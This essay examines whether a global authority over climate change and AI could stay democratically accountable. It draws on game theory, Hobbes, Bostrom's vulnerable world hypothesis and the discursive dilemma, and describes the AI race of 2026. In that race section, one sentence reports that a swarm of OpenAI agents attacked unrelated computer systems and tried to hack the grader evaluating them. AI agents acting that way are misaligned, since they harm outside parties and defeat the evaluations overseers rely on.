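# Could a global authority govern AI and climate change and stay democratically accountable?

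## What kinds of global authority are in question?

A global authority is an institution that makes decisions for people in many or all countries. Thinkers have proposed such institutions for at least seven hundred years, mostly as a way to end war. Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are newer reasons for proposing them. Carbon dioxide emitted in one country warms every other, and an AI system's faults and misuse can harm people whose governments had no say in its development. Some philosophers and political scientists conclude that states need a common authority above them to manage such risks. Others answer that an institution strong enough to do this would threaten freedom, or that citizens could not control it.

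People who disagree about whether a global authority could stay democratically accountable do not always have the same institution in mind. The term can cover anything from a committee of climate scientists, which has little power, to a world state with courts, taxes and police. A decisive objection to the world state may not apply to the committee at all.

### The terms

In an intergovernmental institution, states cooperate, but each takes on only the duties it accepts. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, for example, each government sets its own target for cutting emissions, and the others may criticise the target but cannot change it. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, points out in a note that such arrangements respond to their member states and not to the planet or the climate.

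A supranational institution is a body whose decisions bind member states even when some of them disagree. The European Union (EU) is the standard example. Most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and then apply to every member. In June 2024 six governments voted against the Nature Restoration Law, which obliges states to repair damaged ecosystems, but they are still bound by it. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz argues that a lasting answer to climate change will probably need authoritative international institutions, which may have to make decisions without every state's consent.

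A single organisation can be both kinds of body. Most resolutions of the United Nations (UN) General Assembly are only recommendations, but the Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, unless one of the Council's five permanent members vetoes them.

Global governance, the widest of the terms, covers all the rules, treaties, agencies and forums that manage cross-border problems, with or without a world government. In civil aviation, for example, a UN agency sets common standards, national regulators enforce them, and pairs of governments negotiate who may land where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes a disagreement about how far such arrangements can go. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter favours global governance because it is looser and less threatening than a world government and regulates "without coercion".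 The political scientist Thomas Weiss considers the existing networks and voluntary bodies plainly inadequate, and doubts that anything like effective governance is possible unless some global institutions have supranational features.

A world government is a single political authority over all humanity that can make law, enforce it and raise revenue. None exists, and writers differ on how much power the phrase implies, which explains part of the disagreement over the idea. The international lawyer Richard Falk, who opposes world government, includes general disarmament of states in his minimum definition. Koenig-Archibugi (2024), who defends it in *The Universal Republic*, requires less. His world state must be able to make binding rules on an important range of issues, compel obedience where necessary and collect some form of tax, but it can share any of these powers with national and local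 governments. He calls a world state a universal republic if it is democratic and open to all peoples. Such a state could be federal, with powers divided between the centre and the member countries, but it need not be.

Legitimacy is an institution's right to rule, which is different from its ability to secure obedience. An occupying army may be well able to secure obedience without having any right to rule, and the reverse can be true of a respected scientific panel. *Democratic Norms of Earth System Governance* defines agents of governance as authoritative actors who have both legitimacy and the capacity to act.

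Democratic accountability is the power of those who are governed to demand reasons from decision-makers, judge them, and sanction or remove them. For example, the elected European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission, the EU's executive, by a two-thirds vote. Koenig-Archibugi's minimal test for a democratic state, borrowed from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is that citizens are free to organise, speak and find alternative sources of information, and that all adults can control key officials through free, fair and frequent elections. Most global bodies fall well short of this. They answer to governments, so citizens have to complain through their own foreign ministry, and citizens of a dictatorship have no reliable way to do that.

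### Four rungs of authority

The institutions under discussion form a ladder, on which each rung can demand more of a state than the one below.

1. **A forum or scientific panel.** The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) brings scientists together to assess the published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line. It cannot make a state do anything. Its influence lies in the record it creates, since a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science afterwards. AI now has a counterpart in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appoints on the recommendation of the Secretary-General.

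2. **A framework convention.** This is a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves binding duties to later agreements. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. States that joined it have to report their emissions and meet regularly to negotiate; targets came afterwards, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement. A convention can hold a state to what that state has signed. It cannot add a duty that the state refuses, and it cannot keep the state from leaving. Canada, far above its Kyoto target, simply gave notice in 2011 and left the protocol a year later.

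3. **An agency that inspects and makes binding decisions in one field.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much of the inspecting power. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and check that material has not gone missing, in states that have signed agreements to allow this. Its power to decide is thinner: the agency's board can find a state in breach and call on it to put matters right, but serious penalties depend on the Security Council. For the power to decide, a better example is the European Commission's control of mergers. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of the train-makers Siemens and Alstom that the French and German governments both wanted. A full agency of this kind could make a state open a laboratory or a power station to inspectors, halt an activity there, and accept a ruling that it had opposed. Outside its field it could do nothing.

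4. **A federal world government.** A government of this kind could make a state obey laws on many subjects, contribute revenue and submit to courts. It would also deal with people directly. In Koenig-Archibugi's version citizens elect its officials themselves, so their relationship with it does not run entirely through a national government. He does not require it to rule everyone from the start. It could grow by enlargement, so long as it stayed open, on equal terms, to every population that wished to join.

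Some increases in global authority are larger than others. Under a framework convention, a state consents to each new duty as it arises. When a state joins an agency with binding powers, it consents once, in advance, to decisions whose content it does not yet know, and this is where worries about control by citizens become serious. A world government raises the same worries across a much wider range of subjects, as well as the question of whether anyone could leave.

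The ladder also shows why one can argue for global governance without arguing for world government. Coeckelbergh (2024) makes this point in *The case for global governance of AI*, in reply to critics who think that any global regime for AI must be undemocratic. He writes that such governance can take forms such as agencies, councils and international agreements.

### A short history of the idea

The Italian poet Dante Alighieri argued for world government in *Monarchia*, written in the early fourteenth century. He thought humanity needed peace to pursue its shared purpose, the full development of its intellect. When two rulers of equal rank quarrel, he argued, only a third with wider jurisdiction can judge between them, and the chain of judges must end in a single emperor over all. Dante's contemporary Marsilius of Padua argued that such an empire's authority depended on the consent of its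 subjects, including craftsmen and labourers, who could withdraw it. Another writer of the period, Pierre Dubois, thought such an empire would bring endless war, because distances and local differences were too great for anyone to obey it. He proposed an intergovernmental body to settle disputes among European sovereigns, which Koenig-Archibugi believes may be the oldest plan for an international organisation.

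Some Enlightenment thinkers imagined a world republic rather than a world empire. Immanuel Kant held that reason demands one, but in 1795 he settled for a voluntary federation of free states without coercive powers, partly because states did not want anything stronger and partly because he feared that a world state would become despotic. Anacharsis Cloots, a fellow Prussian who had moved to revolutionary Paris, went further. He argued that sovereignty belonged to humankind as a whole and called for a republic of individuals rather than states, with an assembly of representatives elected from every part of the globe. Robespierre accused him of preferring the title of citizen of the world to that of French citizen, and Cloots was guillotined. The philosopher Condorcet backed Cloots in public but dismissed the universal republic as a "puerile illusion" in a manuscript published posthumously.

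Interest in world government was strongest between the 1930s and the 1950s. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Albert Einstein wanted a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, and the United World Federalists, founded in 1947, campaigned to turn the UN into a federation. Jawaharlal Nehru and Winston Churchill supported the idea, as did the anticolonial leaders of the 1945 Pan-African Congress, who demanded independence for Black Africa within an eventual world federation. The Cold War ended the movement's prospects because the Soviet leadership saw every Western plan as a cover for American capitalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that some earlier visions of world order, including that of the novelist H. G. Wells, took Anglo-American dominance and a civilising mission for granted, which postcolonial critics still hold against the idea. Scholars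 returned to the subject after 2000. In 2003 the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that a world state is inevitable because weapons technology makes states as vulnerable to one another as individuals are without a government. Most political philosophers who write about global justice still say explicitly that they are not asking for a world state.

### How climate and AI became one question

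Writers on climate change were already discussing planetary rule before Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, added AI to the discussion. *Climate Leviathan*, a book reviewed in The Nation's *What Will the State Look Like in an Era of Ecological Disaster?*, imagines a sovereign that declares a global emergency in the name of saving life. In *AI for climate*, Coeckelbergh (2020) starts from the inadequacy of national institutions. Without a framework for collective decisions, states can free ride, benefiting from other states' efforts without contributing. He adds that the problem may be too complex for human intelligence alone. Together, these claims suggest a green world government that relies on AI, or even an AI that governs. Coeckelbergh calls this possibility the Green Leviathan, after the absolute ruler in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, and raises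 it as a warning. He thinks the choice between authoritarian rule and doing nothing is a false one, since some European states already restrict polluting behaviour while leaving their citizens reasonably free.

The 2020 paper treats AI mainly as a tool for tracking emissions or steering people's behaviour, but also as a polluter, because data centres consume so much electricity. By 2024, Coeckelbergh treats AI as something that needs governing in its own right. He argues that its harms, from military uses to lost jobs, cross borders, and that national rules protect only those lucky enough to live under them. He bases this on risks already present rather than on the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Whether one authority should govern both climate and AI is a separate question from whether it should use AI to govern. Coeckelbergh and Sætra (2023) describe the underlying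 difficulty as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy, and ask at what level of governance climate change and AI belong.

When Coeckelbergh writes of making "invisible hands visible", the hands are those of polluters, though readers sometimes take the phrase as a proposal for a visible global authority. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty*, devotes a chapter to invisible hands. Coeckelbergh (2023), in *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, summarises the idea that climate change looks like the work of everyone and so of no one in particular, but that some people have "bigger hands" in it than others, profit more from it and should carry more of the responsibility. Two reviewers of the book describe the idea in the same way. Ritter (2022), in *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change*, reports that Coeckelbergh wants AI to help show who damages the environment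 and who is most exposed to the results. Horyna (2025), in *Zelený Leviathan aneb Poetika politické svobody*, a review of the Czech translation, describes a politics of concealing and revealing.

Coeckelbergh wants action at the global level. In a 2023 essay, he writes that supranational solutions seem necessary and asks, without answering, how anyone could organise democracy on that scale. Bentz, reviewing Coeckelbergh's 2024 book *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, says that it calls for a form of world government. Bentz is hostile to the book on this point, and the description fits poorly with Coeckelbergh's 2024 paper, which treats world government as only one possible form of global governance.

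The demand for visibility can apply to rulers as well as polluters. An authority is visible if people can identify and question its power, which means they know who made a decision, on what grounds, and where to object. It is benign if it uses its power for the common good. An institution can have either quality without the other. A dictator who announces every decree in public is visible but may not be benign. An AI system that quietly rearranges people's options so that they choose the low-carbon one is not visible, though its purpose may be good. Coeckelbergh objects to such "nudging" because it works below the level of conscious choice and bypasses people's capacity to decide for themselves.

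"Benign" is the harder word to apply, because someone has to define the common good. According to Ritter, Coeckelbergh follows the American philosopher John Dewey in holding that neither nature nor tradition supplies a definition, and that citizens have to work one out by taking part in public life and experimenting. If that is right, a global authority could not prove that it was benign by pointing to lower emissions or safer AI. The people living under it would need a way to dispute its goals as well as its results.

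## Why might states fail without a common authority?

The case for an authority above states begins with a claim about how states behave without one. The argument has four premises.

1. Climate change and advanced AI can do grave harm across borders, and no state can protect its people from that harm by acting alone.
2. A state often does better for itself by not restraining its emissions or its AI developers, although every state would be better off if all of them showed restraint.
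3. Agreements that states can ignore or leave will not overcome this temptation in time.
4. An authority that can bind states would overcome it, and would prevent more harm than it did.

The conclusion is that states should set up such an authority. Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject this conclusion, for example because they think the authority would do more harm than it prevented. Whether it would depends largely on how it affected freedom and democratic control. The rest of the argument depends on what states can achieve without the authority.

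### Harm that no state can keep out

A country can hardly protect itself from climate change by acting alone. If it stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, it would still suffer the warming that everyone else causes. The case is less clear for AI, because a government can ban a dangerous system at home. But it cannot easily stop someone abroad from using that system to break into its hospitals' computers.

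The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the premise much more general in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball or, more precisely, that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the condition he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

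That condition has three features. States cannot police their territory well enough to prevent nearly every dangerous illegal act. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And human motives vary widely, with many people and states pursuing their own interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

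The danger can come from a few people or from almost everyone. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb, so a tiny minority of murderous people could destroy most cities. In another, a nuclear first strike is safe for whoever launches it, and ordinary fear might push a government into launching one. He also imagines global warming of 15 or 20°C rather than about 3°C, where millions of people each add a little to a catastrophe that none of them wants. His last case is bad luck, in which a technology has a hidden flaw and even well-coordinated governments would have chosen to use it. A global authority would help little there, since it would presumably make the same mistake.

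Bostrom sees limited promise in stopping technological development or changing human motives, which leaves very effective policing and effective global governance. He thinks people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were a nuclear holocaust.

This argument depends on the hypothesis, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Accepting the hypothesis does not commit anyone to a world government, because any reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems would do. The other premises address whether states can build such a mechanism among themselves.

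### Ten countries and a cut in emissions

To see how the temptation in the second premise works, suppose ten equal countries can each make one cut in emissions. A country that makes the cut loses 4, and every country, including that one, gains 1 from it.

| Number of other countries that cut | Result for a country that cuts | Result for a country that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
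| 9 | 6 | 9 |

If all ten countries cut, each receives 10, pays 4 and gains 6. If none cuts, each gets 0. A lone defector gains 9, because it benefits from the other nine cuts without making its own. A country's own cut costs it 4 and brings it only 1, so it is better off by 3 if it does not cut, whatever the others do. Ten governments that all reason correctly therefore each end up with 0 instead of 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

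A penalty of more than 3 for not cutting emissions makes cutting the better choice. With a penalty of 4, a lone defector gets 5 instead of 9, which is less than the 6 it would get by cutting. If the threat leads every country to cut, no penalty is ever imposed. But the threat has to be credible. If inspectors catch only half of all defectors, the penalty has to exceed 6.

This is the simplest argument for a body that can bind states, but the penalty need not come from a government. Nine countries could impose it on the tenth with a tariff. Even a tariff might be unnecessary if the countries face the same choice every year and each cuts only if all the others did so the year before. A defector then gains an extra 3 once and loses 6 in every later year. Cheating is worthwhile only for a government that values each year's gains at less than a third of the previous year's. But the other nine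 also lose by punishing the defector. They would each still gain 5 if they kept cutting without it and nothing if they stopped, so they will be tempted to forgive it.

A smaller group can also cooperate without the rest. If five countries cut emissions together, they gain 1 each, while the five that do nothing gain 5 each. The total gain is half of what full cooperation would bring, which is much better than zero, but it is shared rather unfairly.

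Nor is the cost of a cut fixed. If cleaner technology brought it below 1, every country would cut for its own sake.

### When the obstacle is mistrust

Some failures to cooperate have a different structure. Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology, and each would prefer to hold back if the other does too. The table shows the result for one state, and the other's position is the same.

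| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

If a state is sure its rival will hold back, it does best by holding back too, which gets it 4 rather than 3. If it expects the rival to race, it should race as well and get 2 rather than 0. This is an assurance game, which can settle with both states holding back or both racing. Two states that both want restraint may still end up racing because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival doing so above two-thirds.

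Verified information can therefore replace coercion. To show each side that the other has stopped, an inspector needs access to laboratories and data centres but no power to give orders. Among the ten countries, an inspector's reports alone would change nothing, because a country that knew all the others were cutting would still gain 3 by not cutting.

### The AI race in late 2026

Which game describes AI depends on what a company or government would do if it knew its rivals had stopped. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said that each company and country was under intense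 competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone together. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed, made his own appeal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one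 another.

Amodei's plan seems like an answer to an assurance problem. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee to check whether it was keeping its promises, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

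Calls for restraint are weak evidence that the caller is willing to show it, because a free rider would make them too. On 29 September six companies signed an accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as one page of deliberately light industry self-regulation. On the same day OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more capable and independent, while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. At the start of December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's essay without a new law or any real enforcement. Eleven weeks is not long for a legislature, though, and Anthropic had shown some restraint without a law by delaying the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

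The AI companies themselves were asking for binding limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies could afford the rules and small ones could not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the companies were in a race to the bottom but questioned whether they should regulate themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. A leading company may well favor a slowdown that preserves its lead.

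Most of this concerns companies in one country, and a US law could bind all of them. The case for an authority above the state depends on a race between states, where the evidence of an assurance game is weaker. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems. It also credits commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. On that view, restraint could reduce those benefits as well as profits.

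A government that is sincerely concerned about a risk may still take it if it fears a rival more. Bostrom gives an example. In 1942, the scientists building the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom asks us to suppose that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending life on Earth, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. The scientists would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler might not wait.

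Washington and Beijing have taken a small step to reduce mistrust with a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The United Nations has less leverage. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that the power to slow AI lies with a few companies and the governments that host them. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complains in the same article that technology companies call on governments to work together but have not taken part meaningfully in UN discussions of AI.

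The second premise therefore has good support as a description of the pressure on AI companies. It is much less certain that states would keep racing if each could verify the other's restraint, because nobody has tried it.

### From Hobbes's individuals to states

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that promises are not enough without a government to enforce them. In this "state of nature", people compete for the same goods, distrust one another and want glory. Even the weakest can kill the strongest through a plot or an alliance, so attacking first is rational. Because everyone fears violent death, everyone has reason to accept a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. Hobbes did not apply this reasoning to states, but *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) does, citing the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the environmental crisis as evidence that the present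 system leaves people in danger.

One way to extend Hobbes's argument is to compare states without a common power to individuals without one, and conclude that they too have reason to create a sovereign over themselves. Sætra prefers an argument that doesn't rely on this analogy. For Hobbes, only individuals and their interests count, so states have no value of their own and are worth obeying as long as they protect individuals. If individuals would be safer under a world government, they have the same reason to want one as they had to want a state. A global authority would also deal with free riders and competition between states, which hinder environmental action.

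The political theorist Charles Beitz had criticized the analogy between states and individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. He argued that states, unlike those individuals, form coalitions, depend on one another and have some means of enforcing their agreements. He added that a strong state has little to fear from a weak one, whereas individuals are roughly equal in their power to kill. Sætra replies that Hobbes's state of nature contains families, alliances and even valid contracts, such as a promise to pay a ransom. Nuclear weapons have also made whole states vulnerable to sudden destruction, and their leaders have always been mortal.

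The reply works better for war than for climate change. A low-lying island may disappear, but a large, rich emitter can expect to survive a good deal of warming, and the consent of large emitters matters most. Hobbes's strongest man submits to a sovereign because he too could be murdered in his sleep, but a powerful state that feels safe has no such reason to submit. Sætra's preferred argument avoids this difficulty by asking what individuals need, but it then depends on whether many states or one would keep people safer. If states matter only as means to people's safety, a Hobbesian should be neutral between the two until somebody shows which does.

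Hobbes himself thought that states could do without a sovereign above them. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, but said this did not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler, because kings still protect their subjects' industry. Hedley Bull, a leading theorist of international relations, went further. He argued that states form a society, with shared rules and institutions that keep some order although nobody rules over them. The war in Ukraine shows both the value and the limits of that order. NATO's members condemned the invasion, imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but they did not fight Russia, and the head of the alliance spoke of a responsibility to stop the war from spreading. This restraint fits Bull's theory, in which great powers do not intervene directly against each other. It helped to prevent a larger war, but it also left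 Ukrainians under bombardment.

Bull compared the condition of states to John Locke's state of nature rather than Hobbes's. In Locke's version, people can recognise one another's rights and cooperate, but they have no impartial judge to settle disputes and no dependable way to enforce a judgment. Sætra answers that Hobbes's state of nature is much closer to Locke's than its reputation suggests. He argues that the famous description of life as "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short" is partly rhetoric, and that the real problem with the state of nature is that cooperation is precarious.

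That may be right about Hobbes, but it weakens the case for a sovereign. Almost any ruler would be better than a war of all against all, but if people in the state of nature already cooperate, though unreliably, they can add what is missing, perhaps a court for one kind of dispute and an inspectorate for another. States have sometimes managed with little more than a treaty. Sætra accepts that they reduced the gases damaging the ozone layer without a world government. But he argues, following the economist Scott Barrett, that climate change demands more than states have so far been able to do together. The third premise therefore has to be established for each problem separately, since it doesn't hold for all of them. It is most plausible where restraint requires a large sacrifice, cheating is hard to see and the harm comes too fast for trust to grow.

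### A moral argument without a race

Coeckelbergh's 2024 case for global governance of AI starts from a responsibility to ensure that such a powerful technology benefits humanity as a whole, and does not rely on the reasoning above. He grants that the world without a global authority might be less bleak than the Hobbesian picture, since the EU, the United States and China had all begun to regulate AI. But he thinks these "islands of regulation" are unjust to everyone who lives elsewhere.

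This argument would hold even if the race ended, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Coeckelbergh is uneasy about the attention superintelligence receives because it adds to the power of people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in his view create the problem and then offer to sell the solution.

Because the argument assumes so little, its conclusion is weaker. People outside the islands may have a claim to protection, but this does not show that a body with power to overrule states must provide it. Their own governments could pass laws or copy European ones. The case for such a body also depends on many governments lacking the money, expertise or bargaining power to make foreign companies comply. That is plausible for small and poor countries, but it might justify financial help or a common treaty before it justified a supranational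 agency.

Coeckelbergh also considers the objection that cultures disagree too much about values to share a framework. He cites human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as evidence of common ground. But states find it easier to endorse values than to accept rulings about what those values require.

### Who would create the authority?

States have already accepted global rules for aviation and nuclear technology, which Coeckelbergh cites against the view that they will never hand over power. The harder case is when each state wants the authority to exist but would rather stay outside it. In the ten-country example, suppose that nine countries set up a body that fines any member for not cutting. Each of the nine gains 5, and the country that refuses to join gains 9. The authority was meant to stop countries from leaving the cuts to others, but a country can still do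 so by refusing to join.

A treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only when all ten countries have signed. A country that refuses then gets 0, because the others will not cut either, while a country that joins gets 6. But the clause gives every country a veto, which it can use to demand special terms. The clause also works only if the other nine would really do nothing after one refusal.

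Sætra acknowledges that states are unlikely to agree on a world government soon, and that one created by conquest, in a world of nuclear and biological weapons, would probably increase the dangers it was supposed to end. Kant thought that a world state would be too large to govern effectively. The remaining option is a gradual transfer of power to an organisation such as the UN, though Sætra concedes that realists have good grounds for thinking this unlikely too. He argues that if a world government is necessary, people shouldn't discard the idea because it is difficult to achieve, and should study and prepare the routes towards it.

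That is a fair answer to someone who calls the goal undesirable, but it is less useful against the doubt that an authority could be established in time. A gradual transfer of power could take decades, and in September 2026 Amodei was worried about what a swarm of AI agents might be able to do within six to twelve months.

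## Could an institution for all humanity decide and act as one agent?

The case for a common authority assumes that it could reach decisions and act on them. To halt a dangerous AI project, it would have to judge the project dangerous, choose a response and keep to it when a powerful member objected. Philosophers say a group has collective agency if it can hold coherent views and aims of its own and act on them. Companies and courts seem to have it. It is less obvious that some two hundred governments, or eight billion people, could have it too, or that the group's decisions would still belong to its members if they did.

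### Crowds, forums and agents

In *Group agency*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2011) argue that some groups are agents over and above the people in them, and that this is not mysterious. Pauer-Studer (2014) calls their account functionalist because it defines an agent by how it turns its motives and its representations of the world into action. Such an agent must have beliefs and preferences about the issues it faces, and act on those preferences in light of its beliefs. A dog meets this definition, a thermostat does if the terms are stretched, and a rock does not.

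A group counts as an agent only if it has a structure that produces both its attitudes and its actions. The passengers in a subway carriage each have beliefs, but as a group they have none unless they start to organise. A court has rules for hearing arguments, voting and issuing a judgment, so it makes sense to ask what the court thinks.

A forum falls somewhere between the two. Its delegates meet under agreed rules, but each speaks for one government, so the forum produces a collection of national positions. The parties to the Paris Agreement, for example, share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, but if their separate targets together fall short, no treaty body has the power to make them raise those targets. Each government may still be consistent by its own standards. A single agent with the same goal would have to raise the targets or admit that it had given up the goal.

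This demand for consistency grows as an institution makes more decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes affect which answer would be consistent. An authority with a ten-year carbon budget would face the same problem every year.

### Three votes on a ban

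Suppose a council of three has to decide whether to ban an AI system. The members agree that they should ban it if it is dangerous and a ban would work, and otherwise leave it alone. They vote as follows.

| | Is the system dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Should the council ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

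The council is inconsistent even though each of its members is consistent. It holds, by two votes to one on each question, that the system is dangerous, that a ban would work, and that there should be no ban. This is called the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found it in courts, where one majority of three judges might find that a contract existed, another that the defendant's conduct would have broken it, and a third that the defendant was not liable.

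The ban would fail if the council voted only on the ban itself, but it would pass if the council voted on the two premises and accepted whatever follows from them. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the procedure can determine whether the ban passes.

The council can even adopt a ban that every member opposes. Suppose the members add a third condition, that the cost of the ban must be bearable, and each member rejects a different one of the three. Every condition then has a two-to-one majority, so voting on the premises produces the ban. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, construct a similar case about employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Premises can also have majority support without a majority accepting all of them in a large electorate. If 51 per cent of voters accept each of two premises,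 as few as 2 per cent may accept both.

The same problem arises when a group estimates quantities instead of answering yes-or-no questions. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is by definition the product of the first two. The panel adopts the middle estimate for each: €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of €2,900 billion. But the first two figures imply a GDP of €2,756 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a contradiction. A global climate body would have to combine judgments on far more than three variables.

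### Why no voting rule solves it

List and Pettit prove that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent (universal domain).
- It gives every member the same weight (anonymity).
- It treats every proposition in the same way, so that if the same people support two propositions, the group accepts both or neither (systematicity).

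They also want the group's views to be as rational as its members' views. The group should take a position on every question, never accept both a proposition and its denial, and accept whatever follows from what it has accepted. No rule for combining members' views can meet all these demands when the questions include two independent propositions and their combination.

The council example shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the council accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members support it. Two members believe that the system is dangerous, two that a ban would work, and two that these are not both true, so the council must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their denials, and it then holds both that the system is not dangerous and that the system is dangerous and a ban would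 work.

Every real institution relaxes at least one of the conditions. The usual choice is systematicity, which lets the council vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. But members may disagree about which questions are the premises. Someone who is more certain that software bans are a bad idea than of anything about this system might reason backwards from that conclusion. The procedure also rewards dishonesty. Member B, who thinks the system is dangerous but a ban would be useless, can defeat the ban by pretending to think the system is safe. Dietrich and List find that many ways of combining judgments are vulnerable to this kind of strategic voting.

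Relaxing anonymity means giving someone, perhaps a chair or a board, the authority to settle contradictions, possibly with a right of appeal. Relaxing universal domain means relying on members' views to converge, for example through discussion. Members can still disagree, as long as they can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, so it is as consistent as that member. If Member C came to believe that a ban would not work, the council would line up in this way with B in the middle, and would judge the system dangerous but decide not to ban it.

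A group can also accept a proposition only when a very large majority supports it. List and Pettit report that this guarantees consistency if the required majority exceeds (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of propositions. With three propositions, a body of 193 states would need 129 votes to accept any of them. With ten, it would need 174, so it would seldom decide anything. List and Pettit also consider letting the group contradict itself, but they reject this because inconsistent judgments are a poor guide to action.

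The theorem applies equally to a national cabinet or a committee of three, and cabinets do govern, so it does not prove that global institutions are hopeless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most specialists have moved beyond the negative reading of a related theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow and now study the trade-offs between decision procedures.

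A democratic authority faces an uncomfortable trade-off between consistency and majority rule. A council that stays consistent by voting on premises will sometimes adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. B and C can then each truthfully tell voters that they opposed the ban. A council that votes only on the conclusion follows its majority but cannot justify its decision. It cannot defend permitting the system by saying that the system is safe or that a ban would fail, because a majority rejects each claim. Democratic accountability includes the power to demand reasons and the power to remove people, and here each voting method supports one but weakens the other.

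### Who belongs to the people?

A state can function despite this tension partly because its citizens accept being outvoted by one another. Critics of global democracy doubt that humanity could do the same, because they think it is not a demos, a people both entitled and able to govern themselves democratically. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) separates these requirements into a compositional question, who should belong to the group, and a performative question, whether that group could make decisions and carry them out.

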